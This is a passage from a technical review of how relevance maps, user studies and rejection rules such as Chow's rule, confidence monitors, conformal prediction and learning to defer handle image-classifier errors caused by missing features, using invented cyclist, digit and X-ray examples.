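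SpRAy also exposed the deep network's reliance on padding in aeroplane pictures. An engineer who knows that a model recognises many horses by their tags has an obvious group to test, horse photographs without tags, though SpRAy doesn't diagnose a particular error.

### Which methods work without the true label

When a classifier is in use, nobody yet knows the true label of a new input. The table shows what each method needs and what it would report for the cyclist with only her upper body visible, whom the model labels "pedestrian".

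| Method | What it needs | What it would report |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise and expectation | The true label and the scores of training images | The bicycle response is below normal for a cyclist |
| Non-target attribution | Images that contain the suppressing feature | A visible bicycle counts against "pedestrian" in this model |
| Pertinent negatives | The predicted label | A faint bicycle would change the label |
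| PCX | The predicted label and the class prototypes | The leg response is below normal for a pedestrian |
| SpRAy | Relevance maps for many images | Groups of pictures that the model classifies in similar ways |

Only pertinent negatives and PCX can explain a new input as it arrives. To find pertinent negatives, Dhurandhar and colleagues ran nine searches of 1,000 steps for each input, which could be too slow for a system that handles many images. PCX does most of its computation in advance, so for each new input it only has to compute one set of relevances and compare it with the stored prototypes.

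An engineer could compute surprise and expectation for the predicted class instead, but $\beta$ would then mostly measure whether the winning logit was low for that class, and would reveal little about a confident error. The engineer could also compare the input with the typical cases of every class. For the hidden cyclist, this would show that a cyclist should have a bicycle and a pedestrian should have legs, but not whether the van was hiding a bicycle or legs.

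PCX would mark the hidden cyclist as unusual, because a typical pedestrian has visible legs, but it would also mark a real pedestrian whose legs are hidden. It would not mark the closed 4 as unusual, because in the invented digit model the 4's stem, left stroke and top stroke contribute 2, 3 and 3 to the logit for "9", the same as in an ordinary 9.

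## Whether relevance maps help people find these errors

A person has to interpret relevance maps and the results of the comparison methods built on them. These methods help only if the map describes the model correctly and the person makes better decisions with it than without it. A correct map doesn't guarantee better decisions. For example, a contrastive map of the cyclist whose bicycle is completely hidden is correct but blank, so an engineer can do very little with it.

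### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether maps depend on the model at all. The researchers drew maps for trained networks, replaced the weights with random ones block by block, starting at the output, and drew the maps again. They did this with a large ImageNet network and smaller networks for digits and clothing. Random weights contain nothing that the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't explain what it learned.

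Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random.

With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks had lost their trained weights, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their relevance stayed similar. But when signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed.

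Both methods multiply by the pixel's value or by its difference from the reference, so blank pixels get zero and the digit's outline stays visible whatever the weights are. For the same reason, a missing feature doesn't appear on the map. Displaying absolute values also hides the signs, which an engineer needs to tell evidence for "4" from evidence for "9".

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet their integrated-gradients maps still showed recognisable digits. An analyst could easily mistake these maps for real explanations.

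*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed the test when the paper used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it seemed. Passing shows that the map depends on the model, but not that it marks the cause of an error.

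### What a relevance score implies

After an error, an engineer usually wants to know how the output would change if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods can't reliably answer this. The theorem covers methods that have the completeness property described earlier and are linear, which means that if no features interact, each one gets the relevance it would get on its own. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

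Even in a model $f$ with one feature, the feature's relevance doesn't determine how the output responds to small changes in that feature. If the feature's value is 1 and the reference is 0, completeness requires its relevance to be $f(1) - f(0)$. This is zero for the functions $0$, $x^2 - x$ and $x - x^2$, but at $x = 1$ the first is flat, the second is rising and the third is falling.

For the general case, suppose someone uses the map to decide which of two ways a model behaves near an input. The theorem says that

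$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where the two terms are the worst-case chances of recognising each behaviour. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and the map guarantees nothing better. The proof requires only that the model could be any of a fairly rich set of functions, which neural networks satisfy.

Real networks might be easier to interpret than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight datasets. They checked whether each method's results could be used to predict if a small increase in a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets. The image tests treated single pixels as features, whereas a person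 looks at whole regions, so they don't show that a relevance map would be as uninformative about a region the size of a bicycle.

The theorem covers only changes that stop short of the reference value, but adding a missing feature is a large change, from absent to fully present. If the feature doesn't interact with others, its relevance against a reference that contains it gives the exact effect of that change on the score, as with the −6 for the hidden bicycle. If features do interact, the relevance and the effect can differ. For example, if a score is $a \times s$ and both features are 1, integrated gradients with a zero reference gives each a relevance of 0.5, although removing either one lowers the score by 1.

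*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a similar limit for much simpler functions, with just one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for methods that score such a group as a whole, for example by giving a bicycle's wheels and frame a single score.

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest the more direct method of changing the feature many times and recording the output. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output changes smoothly, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Changing a few pixels is easier than removing an object from a photograph, which requires putting something else in its place.

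### Covering part of an image

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, studied what happens when black squares replace parts of an image. As they blacked out more of each ImageNet picture, a ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant squares were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new labels were unrelated to what remained. The researchers call this distortion missingness bias.

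The bias can look like the loss of a distinguishing pattern. Suppose a black rectangle anywhere in the image lowers the "cyclist" logit minus the "pedestrian" logit by 6. If that difference is 5.5 for a typical cyclist, covering a tree in the background lowers it to −0.5, and the model outputs "pedestrian" with 62% probability, exactly as it does when a van hides the bicycle. An engineer could wrongly conclude that the model recognises cyclists by the tree.

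Covering the bicycle instead lowers the difference by 12, but only half of that comes from losing the bicycle. To separate this from the effect of the filling, the engineer can cover irrelevant areas of the same size and subtract the average change. The same control works for a chest drain, where the engineer blacks out the drain and then a strip of the same shape elsewhere on the X-ray. Without such a control, the filling itself may account for some of the corrections that Hartley's group achieved by covering regions.

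Missingness bias also distorts maps that engineers make by covering regions. LIME, a common method, covers different combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the resulting scores. When Jain and colleagues ran it on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the top-ranked regions for different colours overlapped hardly more than random selections would. Covering those regions also changed the label no faster than covering random ones.

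A vision transformer allows a cleaner test because it processes an image as a set of squares, so an engineer can leave some out instead of painting over them. When squares were left out, the transformer in the study usually kept its original label or chose a related one. Retraining the ResNet on pictures with half their squares blacked out also reduced the bias, but the retrained network is not the one that made the error. Even a perfect deletion can't show how a hidden bicycle would have affected the classification if it had been visible.

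### Can people spot a wrong label?

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021), 320 people without special training judged whether a network's labels were right. Each person saw a picture, the network's label and its confidence. Some also saw a heatmap or the three training pictures of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the picture being judged. A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third were ordinary errors and a third were adversarial. The table gives the average percentage of correct judgements.

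| Shown in addition to the confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three nearest examples | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal perturbation searches for a small part of the image that gives the predicted class the highest score. The "most prominent object" heatmap came from a separate network and used no information about the classifier. On ImageNet, the heatmaps did not differ significantly from one another, but the nearest examples did significantly better than Grad-CAM. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so a person who always answered "no" would have scored about 67%, which makes these scores less impressive than they look.

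Heatmaps look better if we leave out the adversarial pictures and weight the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Automatically accepting every label above the best confidence threshold was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people who also saw a heatmap were right up to 88.8% of the time. But the heatmap that ignored the classifier helped too, so at least some of the benefit didn't come from explaining the model.

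With the same weighting, the nearest examples gave the best result on dog breeds, 82.9% compared with 81.1% for the threshold alone. Their poor score in the table therefore comes mainly from the adversarial dogs. For those images, the examples often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and people tended to accept the wrong label.

Nguyen and colleagues observe that a heatmap often highlights the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Example images of the predicted class give people something to compare the input with. A person who sees a bee-eater labelled "lorikeet" next to three real lorikeets can notice that it lacks their blue and orange pattern. The examples also helped people accept a correct label that the classifier had assigned with low confidence to partly hidden African hunting dogs.

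Eleven machine-learning researchers also took the test. The six who saw nearest examples averaged 76.7% and the five who saw Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, but the size of the difference is very uncertain with groups this small.

Common automatic scores for heatmaps are a poor substitute for testing the maps with people. They measure how well a map overlaps the labelled object, and their correlation with people's accuracy never exceeded 0.22.

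### Can people spot an unknown shortcut?

A person may fail to catch individual errors but still notice that a model relies on the wrong feature. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the planted signal if adding it to other images made the model assign more than 85% of them to that class.

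One of their measures closely matches the problem of missing-pattern inputs. It compares the maps of a model that relies on the signal with those of a normal model, using only images without the signal. Horse photographs without a source tag and X-rays without a chest drain are examples. If the two models' maps look alike, an analyst gets no warning. None of the methods conclusively detected reliance on the signal in this situation. Heatmaps also produced false alarms, marking the signal for models that did not use it.

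In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on irrelevant signals and did not warn the other. Participants saw heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, or no explanation. Only the concept scores helped people detect the problem, and only when people had been warned and the irrelevant signal was visible.

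Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that the maps may contain information that people can't see. For each planted signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, all on images of simple synthetic shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. On images from the affected class that *lacked* the signal, this classifier was right 84% to 90% of the time with heatmaps, compared with 50% for guessing.

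So a missing feature can detectably change how a map divides relevance among the features that are present. But the classifier learned to detect this change from the maps of 140 networks, and the researchers already knew each network's reliance on the signal. An engineer with one network and an unsuspected shortcut has no comparable set of examples.

### Debugging, auditing and live cases

The evidence for relevance maps is strongest in debugging before release, when engineers have time to test what they find. Lapuschkin's group used the maps to expose reliance on the source tag in horse pictures and, by using SpRAy to group many maps, on the padding in aeroplane pictures. Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps marked tags and stripes well, but not background blur, when the analyst knew which signal to check.

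Simplifying the model can help people more than improving the map. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* cut an ImageNet network's final layer from 2,048 features per class to between 20 and 30, which lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 72.2%. Annotators looked at five of the features used for an unnamed class and guessed which of three pictures the network would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the reduced layer and 36% with the original, where chance was 33%.

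Switching off one feature corrected more than 30% of the simplified network's errors. Annotators who knew neither label agreed that the pattern behind the wrong answer was visible in about 70% of the misclassified pictures, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen feature. Knowing which pattern triggered an error can guide changes to the training data. The paper suggests correcting one error by adding examples of maracas without red tips.

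An engineer auditing a subgroup should start with its error rate, since a map can't show how often the model fails. Maps can then help explain a high rate if they are made from images outside the subgroup, such as X-rays that show a drain. Adebayo and colleagues advise using inputs that contain the suspected signal and mapping the class associated with it. Because false alarms are common, the engineer should confirm the result by covering the drain and running the control described above.

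The evidence that heatmaps help people judge individual live predictions is weak. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which highlighting helped people with other kinds of data, such as tables of medical data used to predict the risk of low blood oxygen. In their own tests with images, heatmaps produced a modest gain at best, and a heatmap made without using the classifier also produced a gain. Their participants were lay people and machine-learning researchers, so the results may not apply to radiologists or dermatologists.

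Nearest examples did better overall, but they could mislead people on missing-pattern inputs. They come from the predicted class, so they can help people see that a picture lacks that class's pattern, as with the lorikeets. But if a model labels a diseased patient "normal", the doctor would see three healthy X-rays that are similar by the network's measure, which could make the wrong label more convincing. Also showing the nearest examples of the disease might reduce this risk, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test that.

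## Which missing-pattern inputs a rejection rule can catch

People can't check every label a classifier produces, so engineers use a rejection rule to choose which ones a person should review. The system computes a score, called a monitor, alongside each prediction, and the rule withholds the prediction when the score indicates a likely error. The rule misses a misclassified cyclist or an undetected disease if the score is similar to that of an ordinary input.

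### Chow's rule

The standard rule, from C. K. Chow's work of 1970, compares the chance of an error with the cost of a rejection. Kalra, Shah and Manwani (2021), in *RISAN*, give the version for two classes, in which a wrong answer costs 1, a rejection costs $d$ and a right answer costs nothing. If $\eta$ is the probability of the first class given the input, the cheapest policy is

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} \text{first class} & \text{if } \eta > 1-d \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } d \le \eta \le 1-d \\ \text{second class} & \text{if } \eta < d \end{cases}$$

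The expected loss from answering is the probability of being wrong, so answering is better than rejecting only when that probability is below $d$. With $d = 0.1$, the system answers when one class has a probability above 90%. If $d$ is 0.5 or more, it never rejects, because the more likely of the two classes is wrong at most half the time.

At $d = 0.1$ the rule rejects the cyclist with only her upper body visible, whom the model labels "pedestrian" with 62% probability. It accepts the closed 4 (94% "9"), the hidden cyclist with a leg showing (98.4% "pedestrian") and the diseased patient without the usual sign (98% "normal"). The rule would reject that patient only if $d$ were below 0.018, which means treating an error as more than 55 times as bad as a review.

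That may well be true of a missed disease, but the rule would then send all 913 patients without the sign to a doctor to find the 17 who are ill.

Chow's rule is optimal when it uses the true probabilities, but a real system has only the network's estimates. Better estimates could help with the picture of the visible leg if most such pictures show cyclists, but they can't help with the X-rays, where the estimate of 98% is already about right.

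### Three monitors and three kinds of error

The most common monitor is the maximum softmax probability, the same number that Chow's rule uses. A second is the maximum logit, which also falls when an input scores badly for every class. The third, the Mahalanobis distance, ignores the logits. It measures how far the activation vector $z$ lies from the centre $\mu_k$ of the nearest class, in units of the activations' normal spread:

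$$M(x) = \min_k\, (z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_k)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The method assumes $\Sigma$ is the same for every class.

Suppose the three features of the cyclist model vary independently around their typical values, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average squared distance from a real pedestrian to the centre of the pedestrian class, measured in standard deviations, is 3, the number of features.

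| Input labelled "pedestrian" | Maximum probability | Maximum logit | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical pedestrian | 99.8% | 4.5 | 0 |
| Cyclist, bicycle hidden | 62% | 1.5 | 16 |
| Cyclist, bicycle hidden, leg showing | 98.4% | 3.3 | 2.6 |

All three monitors catch the first cyclist, whose label comes from a weak default. Rejecting every input with a maximum logit of 1.5 or less would catch this cyclist and reject only about 0.3% of ordinary pedestrians and 1% of ordinary cyclists. It would also reject pedestrians with hidden legs, but those inputs contain no evidence the model can use either.

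The second cyclist partly resembles the wrong class, so catching her means rejecting many more ordinary inputs. A threshold of 3.3 would reject about 14% of ordinary pedestrians and 26% of ordinary cyclists. The Mahalanobis distance does not help here, since she is closer to the centre of "pedestrian" than the average pedestrian is. The more closely an input resembles the wrong class, the more ordinary inputs a rule must reject to catch it. In the invented digit model, the closed 4 has exactly the features of an ordinary 9, so a rule that rejects it must reject every ordinary 9.

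The hardest case is a diseased patient who lacks the sign. The detector labels this patient "normal" because a feature is absent, and any monitor computed from that feature gives the patient the same score as a healthy one.

Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021), in *DOCTOR*, prove a general limit of this kind. Let $\epsilon_0$ be the share of correct predictions that a rule rejects and $\epsilon_1$ the share of errors that it accepts. For any rule,

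$$\epsilon_0 + \epsilon_1 \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if correctly and incorrectly classified inputs have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Among the patients whom the detector labels "normal", the feature is always 0, so TV is 0 for any rule that reads only this feature. To catch 80% of the missed patients, such a rule must reject 80% of the healthy ones, and an engineer could do equally well by picking patients at random.

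A more sophisticated formula doesn't solve this problem. Granese and colleagues propose a monitor that sums the squared softmax probabilities, and they report up to 4% fewer false rejections than earlier methods. With two classes, though, the monitor ranks inputs in the same order as the maximum probability does.

*To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the trust score, which uses training examples instead of the classifier's confidence. The score is the distance from the input to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class, so a low score is a warning. When only the cyclist's upper body is visible, both distances are 1, so the score is 1. When the leg is visible too, the score rises to 2.9 because she is much nearer to the typical pedestrian.

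Before measuring distances, the method can discard the most isolated training examples of each class as possible outliers. This may remove the rare examples that would have placed an unusual input close to its true class. Jiang and colleagues' guarantee also covers only cases where the classifier disagrees with the best possible one. The score may be high when even the best classifier would be wrong, as it would be about the missed patient if it saw only that one feature.

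### Novelty detectors and blurred objects

Most published tests of monitors measure how well they detect novel-class inputs, not errors on known classes. Dietterich and Guyer compared four monitors on novel-class detection. The fourth, DICE, sets 90% of the last layer's weights to zero and combines the remaining evidence from all the logits. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing novel classes from known ones. The two ImageNet columns use different sets of 1,000 novel classes.

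| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNette | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.883 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.818 | 0.732 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.878 | 0.726 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.718 |
| DICE | 0.868 | 0.738 | 0.771 | 0.815 | 0.733 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.597 | 0.540 | 0.454 | 0.635 | 0.515 |

The first three are close. On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit beats the maximum probability by 0.005, while results varied by about 0.03 between random splits of the classes. The Mahalanobis distance does much worse. Dietterich and Guyer had predicted this because the distance gives a feature the same weight for every class, while a logit uses only the features that matter for its own class.

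Their occlusion test is more relevant to missing-pattern inputs. A monitor that detects the absence of familiar features should treat a known object that has lost them as novel. On the PASCAL photographs, the maximum logit separated known objects from novel ones with an AUROC of 0.671. When the researchers blurred the known objects and left the novel ones sharp, the AUROC fell to 0.540, close to chance.

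For a novelty detector these are false alarms, since a blurred dog is still a dog. For a system that sends doubtful cases to a person, they may be useful, because blurring removes most of the evidence the network uses and a person might still recognise the dog. The test doesn't show how useful they are, which would require comparing blurred known objects with sharp ones and checking which of the blurred ones the network had misclassified.

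Dietterich and Guyer also point out that a familiar object can keep the maximum logit high even when the same picture contains a novel one. A clearly visible pedestrian next to the van could hide the uncertainty about the cyclist this way. They suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

### Novelty, uncertainty and error

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that no adjustment will make monitors based on Mahalanobis distance or softmax probability reliable novelty detectors. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and softmax probability measures how strongly the model favors one known label over the others. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different source than the training data, so either can flag an input from the same source or miss one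 from a different source.

In the simplest example, a network learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then tested on dogs. The training task didn't require the features that separate dogs from cats, so the two overlapped almost completely in the network's activations. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

Larger models made the same kind of mistake. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, Li and colleagues set the thresholds of logit-based monitors to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, the monitors also accepted more than 60% of novel images. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several labelled classes, and the models classified these with low confidence even though they came from the training distribution. The monitors separated them from novel images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

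They also found a reason the Mahalanobis distance performed poorly. Restricting it to the combinations of features that best separated familiar from novel images raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations for one set of novel images made the distance worse at detecting others, and an engineer doesn't know in advance which novel images will arrive.

For missing-pattern inputs, the useful question is a third one, whether the label is wrong. Half of the criticism is less serious here, because rejecting a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog is a mistake for a novelty detector but reasonable for a guard against errors. The other half applies in full, because the network misclassifies the dog as a cat for the same reason that the cyclist model misclassifies the visible leg as a pedestrian's, and the monitor gives no warning in either case.

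Li and colleagues then tested the usual remedies:

- Adding the Mahalanobis score to the softmax score helped for some models and datasets and not for others. Where the features overlap, both scores fail together.
- Outlier exposure trains the network to be uncertain on a collection of unrelated images. It improved the detection of most novel classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes whose appearance had changed.
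- Ensembles and related methods measure how much plausible models disagree. With more training data they agree more, so in an experiment with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks the detection of novel inputs got worse.
- An extra "unseen" class worked when the examples resembled what came later. A network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "unseen", rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
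- Scale helped slowly. Even for the largest model, which had trained on internet-scale data, a classifier with access to both kinds of image still had an error of over 5% from features that didn't separate them.
- Generative models, which estimate how probable an input is, didn't become better detectors as they fitted the familiar data better.

Outlier exposure is the most worrying of these for missing-pattern inputs, which belong to known classes but often look unusual. A network that has learned to give low-confidence predictions for all unusual inputs will reject more of them, but it will also misclassify some it would otherwise have classified correctly.

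### Coverage, selective risk and unequal groups

Engineers usually judge a rejection rule by its coverage, the share of inputs the model classifies rather than rejects, and its selective risk, the error rate on those inputs. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and plotting risk against coverage at every threshold gives a risk–coverage curve. With a good rule, risk falls quickly as coverage decreases.

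Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, show how a good curve can hide a bad one. They give each prediction a margin, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong. For two classes, they define confidence as $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the higher probability. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of the margin, the accuracy on accepted inputs at threshold $\tau$ is

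$$A(\tau) = \frac{1-F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

Selective risk is one minus selective accuracy. To see how rejection affects a small group, take the invented classifier that catches 95% of the 900 sick patients with the usual sign and 40% of the 100 without it. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

| Lowest accepted probability | Coverage | Accuracy, all patients | Accuracy, with the sign | Accuracy, without the sign | Accepted misses, with / without the sign |
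|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 89.5% | 95% | 40% | 45 / 60 |
| 88% | 70% | 96.2% | 99.5% | 32% | 4 / 23 |
| 98% | 33% | 98.7% | over 99.9% | 23% | 0 / 4 |

The average improves steadily, but the predictions the system accepts for patients without the sign become less reliable, so a doctor has less reason to believe them. The number of accepted misses among these patients still falls, from 60 to 23 at the first threshold, because the rule rejects two thirds of the group. Rejection therefore prevents some harm, provided somebody examines the rejected cases properly.

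Jones and colleagues found versions of this pattern in five real datasets, using standard models and thresholds on the softmax probability:

- On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group *fell* as the model rejected more inputs.
- On Waterbirds, a set of online comments and a set of chest X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others.
- On MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how one sentence relates to another, it rose from 65% to 75% as coverage dropped to half. In the second-worst group it rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points.

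The X-ray task was to recognise fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a classifier could learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid, as it can with collapsed lungs. A second monitor, which measures how much the output changes when the system randomly switches off parts of the network, gave similar results on all five tasks.

When a group's margins are symmetric and meet a mild shape requirement, as a bell curve does, rejecting more inputs steadily raises the group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%.

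The accuracy gap between groups can widen even when the worst group's accuracy starts above 50%. Jones and colleagues compared each rule with a hypothetical one that accepts the same numbers of right and wrong predictions overall but spreads them evenly across the groups. In the worst groups, the real rules did substantially worse than this comparison rule. At the 88% threshold in the table, for example, accuracy for patients without the sign was 32%, but would be 67% under the comparison rule. They prove that the real rule must do worse in the lower group at every threshold if two groups' margins have the same bell-like shape and one is shifted lower. The X-ray data roughly fitted that description.

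They reduced the gap before adding the rule by training the models with Group DRO. Rejection then improved accuracy in the worst groups at close to the rate expected if it treated all groups alike, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. However, this training needs group labels, which are often missing for the patients in question.

### A guarantee that holds on average

Conformal prediction turns a classifier's scores into a set of possible labels, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. An engineer first runs the classifier on $n$ labelled examples that it didn't train on, and computes $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$ for each, which is high when the true label got a low probability. To miss the true label at most a share $\alpha$ of the time, the engineer sorts these scores and takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Call it $\hat q$.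 The set for a new input contains every label with

$$1 - p_k(x) \le \hat q$$

The system can answer when the set has one label and reject the input otherwise. If the new inputs come from the same source as the $n$ examples, the set contains the true label with probability at least $1-\alpha$, however bad the classifier is.

That probability is an average over all inputs. If 10% of patients are atypical, a 90% guarantee could be met by sets that contain the right label for 95% of typical patients and 45% of atypical ones, since $0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.45 = 0.90$.

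The one-feature X-ray detector is a starker example. If the engineer uses its 1,000 patients as the labelled examples and asks for sets that contain the right label 95% of the time, the score $\hat q$ is 0.047, and every patient without the sign gets the set {normal}. The sets contain the right label for 97.9% of all patients, but for none of the 17 who are ill but don't show the sign.

The engineer can require 95% coverage within each class, sick and healthy, by computing a separate $\hat q$ for each. The prediction sets then include "disease" for all 913 patients without the sign, so these patients get both labels and go to review.

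### Learning to defer

Chow's rule charges the same price for every rejection, as if the reviewer were equally good at every case. Learning to defer replaces this with an estimate of the reviewer's accuracy on the particular input. If $r(x)$ is the probability that the reviewer would be right and $c$ is the cost of asking, the system defers when

$$r(x) - c > \max_k p_k(x)$$

Engineers can train the classifier and this rule together, using examples that record both the true label and the reviewers' decisions. In the picture where only the rider's upper body is visible, the model is 62% confident, but a reviewer who can't see behind the van may do little better, so the system might save the reviewer's time for other pictures. Deferring would make more sense if the picture showed a helmet that the model underweights.

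The choice of objective matters a great deal for rare errors. Of the 913 patients without the sign, the detector labels 896 correctly by calling everyone "normal". Suppose a doctor would find 80% of the 17 sick patients and wrongly suspect 4% of the healthy ones. The doctor would make about 39 errors and the detector 17, so a system that maximises accuracy would never defer to the doctor. If a miss counts as ten false alarms, the detector's errors are equivalent to 170 false alarms and the doctor's to about 70. Deferring all 913 patients is then worthwhile if each review counts as less than about a ninth of a false alarm.

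The method also needs enough past examples of the problem. If the records contain only a handful of hidden cyclists with a leg showing, the system is unlikely to learn that reviewers classify them more accurately than the model does.

### Designs that make errors easier to catch

An engineer can also change the model so that it rejects an input when evidence is lacking. The reward-predicting network of Kang and colleagues, for example, defaults to abstaining in that case. Its rewards are +1 for a right answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds 80%. Chow's rule gives the same threshold for $d = 0.2$.

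On four image datasets, this network scored about the same as a standard classifier on familiar inputs, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. But the standard classifier had no rejection threshold, so the comparison mostly measures the benefit of abstaining. Kang and colleagues say that other methods are probably better at selective classification, and that nobody yet knows exactly when the fallback is reliable.

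The penalty for an error must also be larger when one class is rare. If 2% of patients are ill, always answering "healthy" scores an average of $0.98 - 4 \times 0.02 = 0.90$, more than abstaining, so the network would still default to "healthy". Abstaining would become the default only if the penalty exceeded 49.

Training a network on more classes can improve its features. Dietterich and Guyer chose 10 classes of CIFAR-100 as known and another 10 as novel, then trained one network on the known classes alone and another on those plus the remaining 80. Both used the maximum logit over the 10 known classes as the monitor. The extra classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, and the network's features became more specialised. The Mahalanobis distance still performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.588. The test used novel classes, but extra classes might also help with known objects. For instance,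 training a network to tell cyclists from motorcyclists could lead it to learn about posture and helmets, which the van doesn't hide.

A rejection rule can be more precise when the missing feature is known. Sadhukhan, Palit and Sengupta (2022), in *Reconnoitering the class distinguishing abilities of the features, to know them better*, train one classifier on all the features and another for each feature, with that feature left out. This shows which pairs of classes each feature separates. Covering the top right quarter of a handwritten digit makes a 7 hard to tell from a 1, so the system should not choose between them. Covering the bottom left quarter hardly affects that choice but makes a 5 hard to tell from a 6. On five datasets, the system was much more accurate on the inputs it classified than it would have been on those it rejected.

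A rejection rule would work well for the van if another program could detect that something blocks the view of the rider's lower body. It would not work for the closed 4 or the missed disease, where nothing marks the feature as missing.

Newer detectors examine the features themselves more closely. In 2026, Oh and colleagues found weakly active core features in novel images, and a monitor based on those features might catch a partial resemblance like the visible leg. COSTARR, which Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses evidence that the last layer downweights. Both approaches depend on features the network has already learned.

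A second model can supply the missing evidence only if it uses different features. Shah and colleagues found that several networks trained independently on the same data all relied on the same simple feature, so they would tend to give the same wrong answer. Hiding the dominant feature from one network during training, or giving that network data from another sensor, makes disagreement more likely when the feature is missing.

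Suppose the patients whom the X-ray detector labels "normal" also take a second, unrelated test, which is positive for 70% of the sick and 10% of the healthy. A doctor who reviewed only the positive cases would see about 102 patients instead of 913, and would catch 12 of the 17 sick patients the detector missed. The other five would have neither the sign nor a positive test, and no threshold on either score would single them out.

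## Human review of rejected inputs in safety-critical systems

A rejection rule prevents no harm by itself. After the rule flags an input, a reviewer has to be free in time, the reviewer has to be right, and the reviewer's decision has to take effect. Let $f$ be the chance that the rule flags an error, and let $t$, $r$ and $e$ be the chances that these later steps succeed once the earlier ones have. Review then corrects this share of the errors:

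$$f \times t \times r \times e$$

Human reviewers can correct only the errors that the rejection rule flags. If the rule flags 5% of the classifier's errors, even perfect review corrects only that 5%.

### A screening programme with 100,000 scans

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 scans, of which 1,000 show a disease. The usual sign is missing from 100 of those 1,000, and the classifier labels these 100 "normal". The rejection rule flags 5% of the other 99,900 scans, or 4,995. Reviewers recognise the disease in 70% of the flagged scans that lack the sign. Assume for now that reviewers read every flagged scan in time and that doctors always act on the reviewers' findings.

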